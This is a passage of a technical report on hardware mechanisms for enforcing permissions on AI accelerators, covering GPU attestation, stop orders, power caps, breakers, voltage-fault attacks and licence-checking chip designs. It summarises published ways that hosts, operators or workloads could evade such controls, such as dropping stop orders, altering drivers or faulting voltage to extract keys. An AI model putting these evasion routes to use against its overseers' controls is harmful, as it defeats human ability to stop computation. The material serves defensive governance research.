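An encrypted channel gives little protection if the device at the other end is not a genuine GPU. GPU attestation checks for this in much the same way that AMD's attestation checks the guest. As Schambach and colleagues describe it, a verifier inside the guest sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. The report can hold 64 measurements, which are fingerprints of firmware and configuration. The GPU derives the signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of the firmware it started with. A permanent identity key certifies the signing key, and a chain of certificates links the identity key to NVIDIA.

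The verifier then checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It also downloads NVIDIA's list of expected measurements for that driver and firmware and compares them with those in the report. Revocation gives NVIDIA some power over individual GPUs, because a verifier would reject a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA had revoked. Revocation has no effect on software that never attests the GPU.

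The issuer of permissions would want both AMD's report on the guest and NVIDIA's reports on the GPUs, and NVIDIA's remote service can check them together. If nobody has forged a report, the issuer learns that the right code started and that genuine GPUs were in confidential mode at the time. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so the issuer would have to ask for new reports to learn of later changes.

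Even after attestation succeeds, the GPU driver accepts no work until the user or the attestation software sets a "ready" state, according to NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 (NVIDIA, 2025). The enforcing code might use this state as an off-switch. In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) warns administrators never to clear the ready state after attestation, because the driver then fails to load until someone resets the whole virtual machine. The reset is inconvenient for an ordinary customer but useful to the enforcing code, because the virtual machine starts again from its measured image.

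NVIDIA does not promise in that warning that clearing the state stops a program already running on the GPU. It also says that the driver does the refusing, so a workload that had taken over the guest's kernel might get around the refusal with an altered driver.

### A stop order in transit

Gu and colleagues examined six paths by which the guest and the GPU exchange data. Protection varied from path to path because NVIDIA added it to existing software one path at a time.

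| Path | Protection they found | What stayed exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted commands and replies | Queue positions and message headers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted data | Hints about transfer size, from timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted reports | A marker that moves when a new report arrives |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Encrypted commands for moving data, set up through signed ones | Queue positions and completion signals of the set-up channel |
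| Erasure of GPU memory | Signed but unencrypted commands | The commands and their completion signals |
| Ordinary computation through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Undetermined, because the software is closed | Undetermined |

A stop command from the driver would most likely travel by the first path. The host lacks the key, so it cannot forge the command or turn it into a different one. But Gu and colleagues concluded that a host could change the queue positions to make the GSP take commands out of sequence, repeat them or skip them. They inferred this from the exposed fields and did not report carrying out such an attack. They recommended encrypting the queue's metadata as well as the commands, and disclosed their findings to NVIDIA.

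The obvious danger for a stop order is that the host drops it. The host could block every message to the GPU, but that would also disrupt the workload, so it would do better to drop only the stop order if it could identify it. Gu and colleagues found that the type of longer commands can be identified from the headers with high accuracy. They did not test a stop order, which might be too short to distinguish from other commands.

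The enforcing code can at least detect when an order goes missing, because the GSP encrypts and authenticates its replies and the host cannot forge a confirmation. The code should treat the GPU as running until a valid reply arrives. If none comes, the code can withhold its keys and stop submitting work, but it cannot determine whether the GPU has stopped.

Completion signals from SEC2 are less trustworthy because SEC2 cannot encrypt them. For example, the enforcing code might erase a model from GPU memory when a permission expires. The signature on the erase command prevents the host from changing it, but the host could tamper with the unprotected signal that reports when the work is done. The guest might then treat the model as erased while it is still in memory.

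Withholding new work is probably more dependable than sending a stop order. A host that can drop messages can block a stop order, but it cannot produce validly encrypted commands to keep the GPU busy, so the GPU would run out of work after finishing what it had already accepted. Withholding work would not stop a program that loops on the GPU indefinitely. The method also assumes that NVIDIA protects ordinary computing commands as well as it protects the paths that Gu and colleagues could inspect.

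### What the guest can restrict

The guest controls the GPU's access to guest memory by choosing which pages to share and, with trusted I/O, which private pages to open to it. The guest can also decide which data and models to decrypt for the GPU.

The guest has coarser control over the work. Gu and colleagues found that a program using CUDA gets its encryption keys from the driver in the guest's kernel, so the kernel should be able to keep a program from submitting protected work by withholding the keys. Once the program has its keys, however, its own CUDA library prepares the computations without passing each one through the kernel, so the guest can approve a program but not every command.

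One possible improvement is to inspect programs before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues mention Honeycomb, a 2023 research system that analyses GPU programs when they load to check whether they are safe to run. A similar check could reject programs outside an approved list, but it would have to cover every way of loading code.

The enforcing code also cannot limit a workload to part of a GPU, because NVIDIA does not support its two main GPU-sharing features, Multi-Instance GPU and Multi-Process Service, in confidential mode. The rule that one guest must take every GPU on the server comes from NVIDIA's container platform. In its August 2025 release, NVIDIA also allowed several confidential virtual machines on one server, with one GPU each. An enforcing guest on such a server could not control the other virtual machines' GPUs.

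All these restrictions depend on keeping the guest secure. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, observe that most designs for protected GPUs rely on a TEE on the main processor to protect the driver. If an attacker controls the guest, the GPU's encryption protects the attacker's commands just as it protected the owner's.

That attacker might not need to break anything. Schambach and colleagues point out that Kubernetes, which many cloud providers use to manage programs across servers, lets an administrator open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as root there. Their system measures each application separately, releases secrets only to one that passes, and disables tools for copying the application's memory. In their tests, it added no significant slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine and GPU. The example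 server's operator therefore must not keep a management account inside the guest.

### Routes around the guest

A GPU can also exchange data without going through the guest, and NVIDIA's protection of that traffic has varied by generation. Protected PCIe, Hopper's mode for eight-GPU guests, encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink. Gu and colleagues attribute this omission to performance. An owner who could tap the NVLink connections or the switch chips might read or alter the data passing between GPUs.

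Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the chips have dedicated hardware that encrypts at close to full link speed. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited each Blackwell guest to one GPU, but a user in the same thread later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590.

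The next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every link among 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE. This could bring a much larger training job under one set of protections. But the rack uses NVIDIA's own Vera processors, so SEV-SNP would have no role in it.

Encryption hides the traffic on a link but does not limit it. A cap on communication between chips, like the one Ansari reviews, would need a separate mechanism to count or slow the data. In the example server, NVLink connects only GPUs that belong to the guest, so the workload cannot use it to send data outside the guest. In a rack-scale system, NVLink joins GPUs across many server trays, and confining a workload to one tray would depend on how the rack is configured.

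Direct network access is a more serious bypass on ordinary GPU servers. GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without passing the data through main memory. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode, so data bound for another server must first go through the guest's memory, where the guest's kernel can refuse to send it. This makes the guest a useful place to enforce isolation, even on machines with network cards wired directly to the GPUs.

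That checkpoint may not last, because large training jobs depend on fast connections between servers, which gives NVIDIA a strong reason to restore direct access. AMD already presents programmable network cards as devices that a guest could trust. If a future version lets such a card exchange data directly with a GPU, the guest will have to control the card as well. Even today, a workload with root access could use the guest's ordinary network connection, unless the enforcing code runs with more privilege than the kernel and restricts that connection.

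Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU blocks the BMC from reaching a customer's data and limits it to basic health information. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips, and the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. These limits protect the guest's secrets, but the BMC may still be able to cut the power.

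### When the host takes the GPU back

The guest cannot stop the host from taking back a GPU. Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile host can detach a GPU, reattach it or assign it to a different guest. NVIDIA excludes denial of service from its threat model, and Nertney and Mandakolathur give the example of a malicious hypervisor that disconnects the GPU's power.

With trusted I/O, the hypervisor can still unbind a device at any time without involving the guest, even if the device has stopped responding or been removed. A cloud provider needs this ability to recover hardware from a crashed guest, but it also gives the host final control over who uses the GPU.

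The host can take the GPU away from the guest, but it should not be able to obtain the guest's secrets or take over the job that was running. Under TDISP, a device must erase the guest's data before it returns to the Unlocked state. NVIDIA's GPUs likewise will not start a new encrypted session until a reset has wiped them and destroyed the old session keys.

When the permission in the earlier example expires at noon on Friday, the enforcing code stops submitting work. The operator then ends the guest, resets the GPUs and turns confidential mode off, losing the model in GPU memory. If the enforcing code held the only key to the saved copies, the whole training run is lost too. But the operator still has eight working GPUs and can assign them to an ordinary virtual machine that afternoon.

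That virtual machine does not have to attest the GPUs, and nothing in NVIDIA's description of confidential mode suggests that the GPUs store a record of the expired permission. If the operator later assigned the same GPUs to another confidential virtual machine, the issuer could recognise them by their permanent identity keys.

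## Who can cut or limit an accelerator's power

The operator in the Friday example kept eight working GPUs because their electricity never depended on the guest. Power reaches a GPU through a chain of equipment, from the building's switchboard to a voltage controller next to the chip, and someone can reduce or cut it at almost every stage. These commands go either in-band, through the operating system and NVIDIA's driver, or out-of-band, through the baseboard management controller (BMC), which needs neither. A confidential virtual machine can normally use only the in-band route.

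### From the chip to the building

The GPU's firmware, together with the driver, continually adjusts the clock and voltage as the work changes, and slows the clock when the chip exceeds its power limit or overheats. An administrator can use the driver to request a lower power limit or a fixed clock rate, within the range that NVIDIA allows. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), a study from Microsoft Azure, reports a delay of a few milliseconds for such in-band changes.

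Cloud providers usually can't use this fast route on a customer's virtual machine. When a hypervisor passes a whole GPU through to a guest, it loses control of that GPU, because the in-band tools need the driver, which is in the guest. On the example server, the enforcing code therefore has faster power controls than the operator, and so does the workload if it gains root.

The operator has to set power caps out-of-band, through the baseboard management controller (BMC). On servers with NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs, Patel and colleagues found that an out-of-band cap could take 40 seconds to apply, and that the interface sometimes failed without reporting an error or completion. A data centre's battery system may require the cap within 10 seconds. Newer hardware may be faster. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), one of the few recent comparisons,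 reports that in-band capping on B200-generation GPUs takes far less than 40 seconds, but this does not establish the out-of-band delay on those GPUs.

The out-of-band interface also has a quicker control, the power brake, which sharply slows the GPU. A server's power supply can also trigger it through an electrical signal. Patel and colleagues describe the brake as bringing GPUs almost to a halt within five seconds. NVIDIA's *nvmlClocksEventReasons* specifies only that the core clocks are reduced by a factor of two or more, so an issuer of permissions could count only on halving the clock. The brake can also engage unintentionally. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support note about H100 servers, lists the signs as a drop in GPU performance and an entry in the nvidia-smi log.

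Confidential mode limits the BMC to basic health information about a GPU, so it is unclear whether the BMC can still set a power cap, but it can still cut power to the whole server. Both the BMC and the host can switch confidential mode on or off, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the power equipment beyond the server at a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Main switchboards of about 3 megawatts feed smaller switchboards, which feed power panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts, which feed the racks. Breakers at these levels trip on sustained overloads. A panel's breaker tolerates a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within 60 seconds at 40%. Such a breaker limits the total power a group of racks can draw, but it won't stop one server whose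 permission has expired unless someone deliberately opens the breaker.

To stay below those limits, Meta runs a program called Dimmer. It averages the power at each panel or switchboard over seven seconds, and when the average approaches 97% of capacity, it starts lowering the power limits of the GPUs downstream. The servers receive and apply a new limit in less than a second. Meta's own software runs on those servers, which probably explains why its caps take effect so much faster than a cloud provider's.

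| Where someone can set the power | Who gives the order | Typical delay | What protects the order | What the guest can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | The firmware itself, within its limits | Continuous adjustment | NVIDIA's signature on the firmware | Check the firmware version and read its reports |
| Driver | Root in the guest | Milliseconds | Encryption between guest and GPU | Issue the order and read the reply |
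| Processor's voltage regulator | The processor, and on some boards the BMC | Short enough to disturb one calculation | Nothing effective on some older boards | Nothing |
| BMC's cap on a GPU | The operator | Up to 40 seconds on A100 servers | The BMC's login | Read the resulting limit |
| Power brake | The BMC or a power supply | About 5 seconds | Control of the BMC or the wiring | See that the brake is on |
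| Rack power supply | The operator | Depends on the equipment | The operator's own access controls | Nothing |
| Building breaker | An overload, or a person | A minute or more for a moderate overload, at once by hand | Locks and guards | Nothing |

The guest can issue an authenticated order only at the driver level. Every layer beyond the driver can override that order by cutting the power, and the guest cannot override those layers.

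### Faults through the voltage supply

A voltage regulator converts the server's supply to the low voltage that a processor needs. If the voltage drops slightly too far, the processor may keep running and produce wrong results. Someone who controls the power may therefore be able to attack the code that enforces power limits and isolation.

*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) demonstrated this on an eleventh-generation Supermicro board. The attack targeted SGX, an Intel TEE that protects part of a program, called an enclave. Earlier researchers had broken SGX by lowering the voltage through a setting inside the processor. Intel then disabled that setting and let remote parties confirm through attestation that it was off. But the Supermicro board had another route to the voltage regulator, a management bus shared with the BMC. The BMC accepted altered firmware, and a host administrator could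 send it commands without its password.

When Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage while an enclave computed digital signatures, 194 of 253 tests gave faulty results, and 66 of those results revealed the enclave's private key, roughly one key every nine minutes. They also used the regulator to raise the voltage to as much as 2.84 volts, above the processor's maximum of 1.52, which permanently destroyed two processors. On a board from another manufacturer, ASRock, they could not set a precise voltage but could switch the regulator off. Restarting the server remotely then left it in an endless boot loop, and an administrator had to cycle the power by hand.

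Supermicro had already closed these routes on its twelfth-generation board when Chen and Oswald reported them. The BMC on that board checks a signature on new firmware and filters commands to the management bus, and the processor is no longer connected to the regulator's bus. On the example server, the signature check, if it works, would stop both an intruder and an operator with the BMC's password from loading home-made firmware. Chen and Oswald cautioned that the BMC's software is complex and may contain other flaws.

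Chen and Oswald were more worried about attestation. SGX attestation cannot show whether the BMC's firmware is genuine, or whether anything on the board can reach the regulator. SEV-SNP has a similar gap because its report covers the guest and AMD's platform but not the BMC. *PMFault* did not test an AMD processor, so it doesn't show that the same faults would expose the enforcing code's keys. But an issuer who receives a valid SEV-SNP report still doesn't know who controls the voltage. In the long term, Chen and Oswald recommended a regulator with a hard-wired safety limit to prevent destructive voltages. They also wanted the processor package to monitor the voltage it receives and contain a fully integrated regulator, to protect enclaves against faults.

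They also noted that expansion cards can share the management bus. On their Supermicro board this connection was off by default, but if an administrator turned it on, a graphics card with compromised firmware could reach the processor's regulator. In the example server, a similar connection would let a GPU attack the processor that is supposed to control it.

Software can also induce faults in GPUs by changing their voltage and clock rate. *Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) assumed a cloud in which the hypervisor managed the GPU's power but could not read the guest's memory or the GPU's. Each setting could be allowed on its own, but the hardware did not stop software from combining a high clock rate with a voltage too low to support it. On three ordinary NVIDIA GPUs, carefully timed faults reduced the accuracy of small image-recognition networks by an average of 64.5% and a maximum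 of 78.3%. Random faults on one of the GPUs reduced accuracy by only 1.9% to 6.8%, because neural networks tolerate many small errors.

Wang and Oswald concluded from this line of work that GPUs lacked safeguards in their power management and left too much of it to the processor. Two things have changed since *Lightning*. In the example server, the guest holds the driver and the GPU's firewall blocks most of the registers that a host could otherwise change, so the host can no longer use the method that Qiu and colleagues used. NVIDIA has also added a setting that shifts the relation between voltage and clock rate on its Rubin generation and later. The setting accepts only negative frequency offsets, which is the safe direction because a slower clock needs less voltage.

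If the guest has the driver, a misbehaving workload can use the power controls instead of the host. Qiu and colleagues attacked neural networks, not the GPU's security firmware, so it is an open question whether such a workload could use voltage faults to make the firmware skip a check.

### Why a cap is weaker than a cut

A GPU under a power cap keeps computing, often at nearly full speed. In Meta's simulations of large training runs, lowering the GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced its performance by 5%, and lowering it to 900 watts reduced it by 12%. A training run that takes 100 days at full power would therefore take about 114 days at 900 watts. The GPU's memory was as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but 15% slower at 800.

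Meta chose a limit in this range because a lower limit on each GPU let it fit more GPUs into the same power budget, which raised the whole site's output by about 10%. It planned for 960 watts per GPU and later settled on 1,020. If an authority capped such a site at 1,000 watts per GPU, the cap would be close to the limit the operator already uses.

A power cap also has no effect on work that draws less than the limit. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) makes this point about language models, which spend much of their time fetching data from memory when they generate text. Their power draw stays low because the arithmetic units are underused. Locking the clock at a low rate works even when power is low, but it mainly slows arithmetic and leaves memory at its normal speed. Either control can help slow a training run, but would be much less useful for stopping a dangerous model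 that is already running.

Sources disagree somewhat about how firmly a cap holds. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* treats it as a dependable bound on each GPU's peak. *PACER* (2026) cites several studies in which power peaks noticeably exceeded the cap. These peaks are a serious problem when sizing a power supply, but they probably matter little for enforcement because a brief overshoot adds hardly any computation.

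Dimmer's minimum power limit is the more important weakness. When Ardestani and colleagues had Dimmer lower some servers' GPUs to that limit in one test, the servers' average power fell by only about 7%. Six minutes after the overload ended, a timer restored the normal limit. That is sensible for an operator who wants the GPUs working, but an enforcement scheme would need a cap that stays in place until someone with authority lifts it.

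The GPUs in a large training run work in step, so they all wait for the slowest. Meta found that slowing a single GPU can slow the entire job, which also reduces the power that the other GPUs draw. Code that enforces a power cap on one server could therefore slow a run across thousands of servers, at least until the operator noticed and removed that server from the job.

### Following a stop order

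Suppose again that the permission expires at noon on Friday, and the enforcing code withholds its keys and also tries to stop the GPUs. No single nvidia-smi command switches a GPU off. The enforcing code would have to end the workload's programs, lower the clocks and power limits to their minimums, and put each GPU into what NVIDIA calls a drain state, in which it accepts no new programs. Once the GPUs were idle, a reset would clear them. The table traces this attempt and a separate order that the issuer sends to the BMC.

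| Stage | How the order can fail | How someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing code | The hypervisor pauses the guest, or a workload with root kills the code | The operator starts a guest without the code |
| Driver | A workload that controls the kernel alters the driver | Root raises the limits and unlocks the clocks |
| Shared memory | The host withholds the message | No reversal here, because the host cannot forge a new command |
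| GPU firmware | A flaw or a malicious signed version ignores the order | A reset and a new guest bring back normal operation |
| Network to the BMC | The operator blocks the message | No reversal here |
| BMC | The operator refuses, or altered firmware reports success without acting | The operator switches the server back on |
| Power supplies | Faulty or altered equipment keeps supplying current | The operator restores the supply |

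The command from the guest can fail at more points, and its effects are easy to undo. Nertney writes that in-band control cannot gain permanent administrative access to the GPU, so that one customer cannot leave it unusable for the next. This protects cloud providers from vandalism, but it also suggests that the enforcing code cannot leave a GPU disabled after the guest ends.

The BMC's order has a much stronger effect. Once the server loses power, the GPUs stop regardless of their firmware and lose the model in their memory. But the enforcing code stops too, and nothing obliges the operator to restart it when power returns.

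The usefulness of the baseboard management controller (BMC) depends on who the opponent is. If the operator is trustworthy but the workload is not, the BMC is a good place to make the final decision to cut power, because it runs on a separate computer that the workload should not be able to reach. The operator could set the BMC to cut power when it stops receiving a regular signal from the enforcing code, so a workload that killed that code would also shut down its own server.

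Meta already does something similar with power caps. Its control system, Dimmer, sends each server a regular heartbeat signal, and if the signal stops, the server lowers its power limit to a level that is safe for the whole site. But this limit leaves the GPUs running, and Meta can rewrite the software that applies it.

The BMC adds little protection against a hostile operator, who controls its network and passwords and can ignore a stop order. The operator can also obey the order, let the issuer see the server shut down, and switch it back on an hour later.

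### Confirming that the power fell

The enforcing code can check whether a stop order worked by querying the driver for the GPU's power draw, its clock rate and the reasons for any slowdown, including how long each has applied. It can also query the enforced power limit, which NVIDIA's reference page *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_enforced_power_limit* describes as the limit that the driver enforces after taking all limiters into account.

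These reports come from the components that were supposed to carry out the order. If the GPU's firmware ignored it, the same firmware could report 200 watts while the GPU drew 1,000, and encryption would only protect the false figure in transit. The reports can help catch accidents, such as a cap that failed to apply, but they can't show whether the firmware is reporting false figures.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) can measure the whole server's power without relying on the GPU's own readings, but the operator controls the BMC. In the systems that Patel and colleagues studied, it took measurements every one to five seconds. GPUs account for only about half of the power budget in A100 servers, so a whole-server reading gives only a rough idea of GPU activity.

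An independent instrument is useful even when nobody is cheating, because a power supply's own readings can be wrong. Meta's engineers compared the readings from rack power supplies with those from an oscilloscope on the rack's input and sensors at the power panels. The power supplies consistently read too high, probably because their makers considered overestimates safer. Meta found that the 70th percentile of each minute's readings best matched the panel sensors, and has used that figure since. An inspector would need a similar calibration before treating a discrepancy of a few percent as evidence of cheating.

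*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, includes power measurements outside the chip among the checks for a monitored site. The paper lists as an advantage that such measurements might work on chips without built-in security, but leaves open whether this is true in every case. For the example server, a sealed meter on the supply cables could send signed readings straight to the issuer. If the power draw fell to the idle level at noon and stayed there, the issuer would have good evidence that the GPUs had stopped heavy work, without having to trust the guest, NVIDIA's firmware or the BMC.

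The meter has to be close to the server. A machine like the DGX B300 draws 14.5 kilowatts, about 7% of a full 197.5-kilowatt panel, and a single GPU draws about half a percent. Someone could hide that much power use from a meter on the panel by turning down other equipment. The meter must also cover every power cable to the server, or the operator could feed some of the power supplies through an unmetered cable.

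An outside power meter can support a claim that GPUs are off much better than a claim about what they are computing. Training runs make thousands of GPUs pause and resume together, and the resulting power swings can threaten the electricity grid. To smooth them, Meta wrote a program that fills the pauses with pointless arithmetic. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows the training by less than 3%. The same program would also blur the rhythm by which a meter might recognise training.

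### A breaker outside the server

Unlike a meter, which only measures power, a breaker on the server's supply can cut it. If the issuer's representative controls the breaker, the order to stop no longer passes through the guest, the driver, the GPU or the BMC. Software cannot close the breaker again if closing it requires a key and a person at the panel. If the breaker also opens whenever it has received no valid permission for some time, a communication failure that lasts that long cuts the power instead of leaving it on.

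A power cutoff needs to sit between the backup supplies and the server. Patel and colleagues show backup generators and battery units between the grid and the racks, so a server would keep running on these reserves if only the grid connection were cut. Opening a breaker at the panel avoids this, but it also stops everything else on the panel, including servers with valid permissions. A separate breaker for each server would leave the others running, but would cost more to install and guard.

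Koopmanschap and Barten consider cutting power to a whole facility from a single point to be the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt. Their argument depends mostly on the assumption that every relevant chip is already in a monitored facility, with inspectors who have continuing physical access. An operator alone in the building can run a cable around the breaker or move the GPUs, and a smuggled server would never be behind the breaker.

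## Designs in which the accelerator runs only with permission

A breaker outside the server works only while the server is connected through it. Designers worried about smuggled or hidden hardware have therefore tried to build the cutoff into the accelerator and make "off" its default state. The accelerator needs an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, in order to run. When the licence expires, the accelerator stops without needing a stop order that someone could block.

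Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an off signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location, so such a chip must run only with permission. An owner who isolates the chip also prevents it from receiving its next licence.

The permission on the example server also expired, but it restricted only a guest that the operator could replace. If the accelerator checks the licence itself, replacing the guest does not avoid the check. The host can still block a licence from reaching the chip, but that only makes the chip stop sooner.

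### How a chip checks its licence

The CNAS report and work by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the idea in outline, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, turned it into a detailed design. The licence is a small file that names one chip and gives a serial number and a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The 2025 design adds a fresh challenge, a number that ties each licence to a single request. Combined, the procedure looks like this:

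1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero and refuses to compute.
2. It outputs its identity and a challenge that it has never used before. The owner passes both to the authority that issues licences, over a network, by email or on a storage device.
3. The authority decides whether the chip may run. If so, it signs a licence that names the chip, repeats the challenge and states an allowance.
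4. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored inside it, and checks that the identity and the challenge are its own.
5. If everything matches, the chip adds the allowance to a counter and starts work.
6. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and asks for another licence.

The check in step 4 is only as trustworthy as the firmware that performs it. The chip therefore needs secure boot, which allows it to start only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Otherwise, the owner could load firmware that skips the check. The chip also needs protection against old firmware, because releases from before the licensing scheme are also validly signed. The usual protection is a stored minimum version number that can only increase. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip whose minimum still allows it. The authority should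 therefore request a signed report from each chip of its current minimum.

The chip's identity has to be permanent, or an owner could give thousands of chips the same identity and share one licence among them.

The challenge needs a source of random numbers that the owner cannot bias. A chip without one must record the licences it has used in storage that the owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is not enough, even if the chip signs its records, because the owner can save an old copy and put it back. Tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore would work, though Petrie expects existing chips to have perhaps tens or hundreds of unused bits.

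For a licence to expire, the chip needs a meter or a clock. Petrie counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can do without knowing the date. But an unused licence then never expires, so an owner could hoard licences in case the authority stops issuing them. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only to chips that can prove they have used the old ones. A calendar date would prevent hoarding more directly, but the chip would need a clock that the owner could not turn back, even with the power off. An owner might also tamper with the meter's wiring, so Petrie suggests taking several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

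### How much computing a licence allows

The authority cannot recall a licence from a chip it can't reach, so the length of the licence determines how much work an owner can finish after the authority changes its mind. Take 10,000 accelerators that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and suppose the owner achieves 40% of that speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

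Over a 30-day licence, the cluster performs about 10^25 operations. Over a one-hour licence, it performs 1.4 × 10^22, or 720 times fewer.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 10,000-accelerator cluster would need ten consecutive monthly licences to reach that threshold, so the authority would have nine chances to refuse a renewal. But O'Gara and colleagues also note that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 advanced chips. At the same speed per chip, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 operations within its first 30-day licence, so monthly renewal would be much too slow for the largest operators.

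Shorter licences are harder to record on the chip. If a chip blows one fuse for each licence and lasts five years, monthly licences would take about 60 fuses, which an existing chip might have. Daily licences would take about 1,800 and hourly ones about 44,000, so very short licences practically require the fresh challenge instead of a stored record. Shorter licences also make honest owners more dependent on the connection to the authority. Petrie recommends licences that last days, so that an owner who loses the connection has time to send the request another way.

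### Firmware on chips already sold

The check can be added most quickly to the accelerator's existing firmware. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that chips with the right security features could support licensing within a year. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and protection against old firmware. Petrie inferred from this that the H100 has the protected storage too, but could not tell how much of it is free.

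NVIDIA would have to write or at least sign the update, and owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them, or that owners who refuse could lose their warranty or favourable treatment in future export applications. These measures might persuade a cloud company, but they would do little to influence the owner of a smuggled chip, who has no warranty to lose and good reason to keep the old firmware.

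*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic about existing hardware. It finds that manufacturers cannot add location-reporting mechanisms to many chips already in use, so those chips will remain a gap for as long as they are useful. The same reasoning applies to licences. An owner could also combine licensed chips with older unlicensed ones, since newer training methods work better on mixed hardware than earlier methods did.

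Secure boot also relies on a single firmware check, so someone with physical access might get altered firmware past it by disturbing the chip's voltage during the check. But Petrie argued in 2024 that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A separate processor could do the checking instead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes such a system, called FlexHEG. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The rules can be much more specific than a licence. For example, the guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run across many accelerators without showing the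 model to an inspector. The processor would accept new rules only with the approval of parties named in advance.

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what the owner is promising. If the owner only needs to prove what the accelerators did in the past, evidence of tampering is enough. A promise about the future also has to hold when the owner no longer cares whether tampering is detected, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before an intruder can bypass the rules or extract the keys. In one design Ansari describes, the chip does this by blowing microscopic fuses when it detects an intrusion.

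In the more robust version of the design, the guarantee processor sits in the accelerator's data path, possibly by replacing the network card. This would let a third party build much of the system without redesigning the GPU. It would also give the guarantee processor good control over isolation, since data for other servers would have to pass through it. It gives less control over a small job, because a GPU working alone might not need the network card.

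A guarantee processor in an expansion slot could perhaps inspect the GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode, which keeps the host out of the GPU, would also block the guarantee processor unless NVIDIA changed that protection.

Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which is one reason they favour add-on parts for existing accelerators. They estimate that manufacturers would take one to four years to build it into all leading designs. Older accelerators would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Add-on parts would arrive sooner, but an owner could probably detach them more easily.

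### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design removes the single point of attack by spreading thousands of security blocks across the accelerator's own chip. Each block does a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. Each keeps its own allowance and checks its own licences. When its allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that work, and the chip's results become useless.

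Petrie puts each block at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors. The main version stores only the authority's public key, fixed in the circuit at manufacture, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secret to steal. The transistors that check the licence sit beside those that do the essential work, so anyone who tries to cut out the check risks breaking the chip.

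Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, and an attacker can bypass any one of them with a probability of 0.99. If the blocks fail independently, the probability of bypassing all of them is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. An owner with 10,000 such chips would not expect to unlock even one.

If the blocks share a flaw, an attack that works on one works on all, and the probability goes back up to 0.99. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw matters, because it is over 200 times the 0.00004. Past a certain point, adding blocks improves security very little, and it depends instead on how differently the designers built them.

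Petrie recognises this and proposes mixing several kinds of block. Some would replace the random challenge with a counter, some would use a different type of cryptography, and some would use no cryptography and instead require parts of a long secret stored in the block. The authority would still have to guard its keys and secrets, because a thief who stole them all could unlock the chip without attacking it. Designers must also make sure that no useful route through the chip avoids the blocks, because an owner who found one could adapt the workload to it.

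The design needs a new generation of chips and the cooperation of a chip company. A faulty block could lock out a legitimate user. The chip must also export about 10 kilobytes of challenges for each renewal. A malicious chip might hide stolen data in these challenges, which could worry the owner of a data centre that has no outside connection.

An authority may also not want to stop the accelerator completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete stop disrupts other work on the same system and that not every threat calls for one. The paper proposes hardware that slows AI work by degrees, and adds that existing enforcement proposals are mostly policy ideas, not designs engineers could build.

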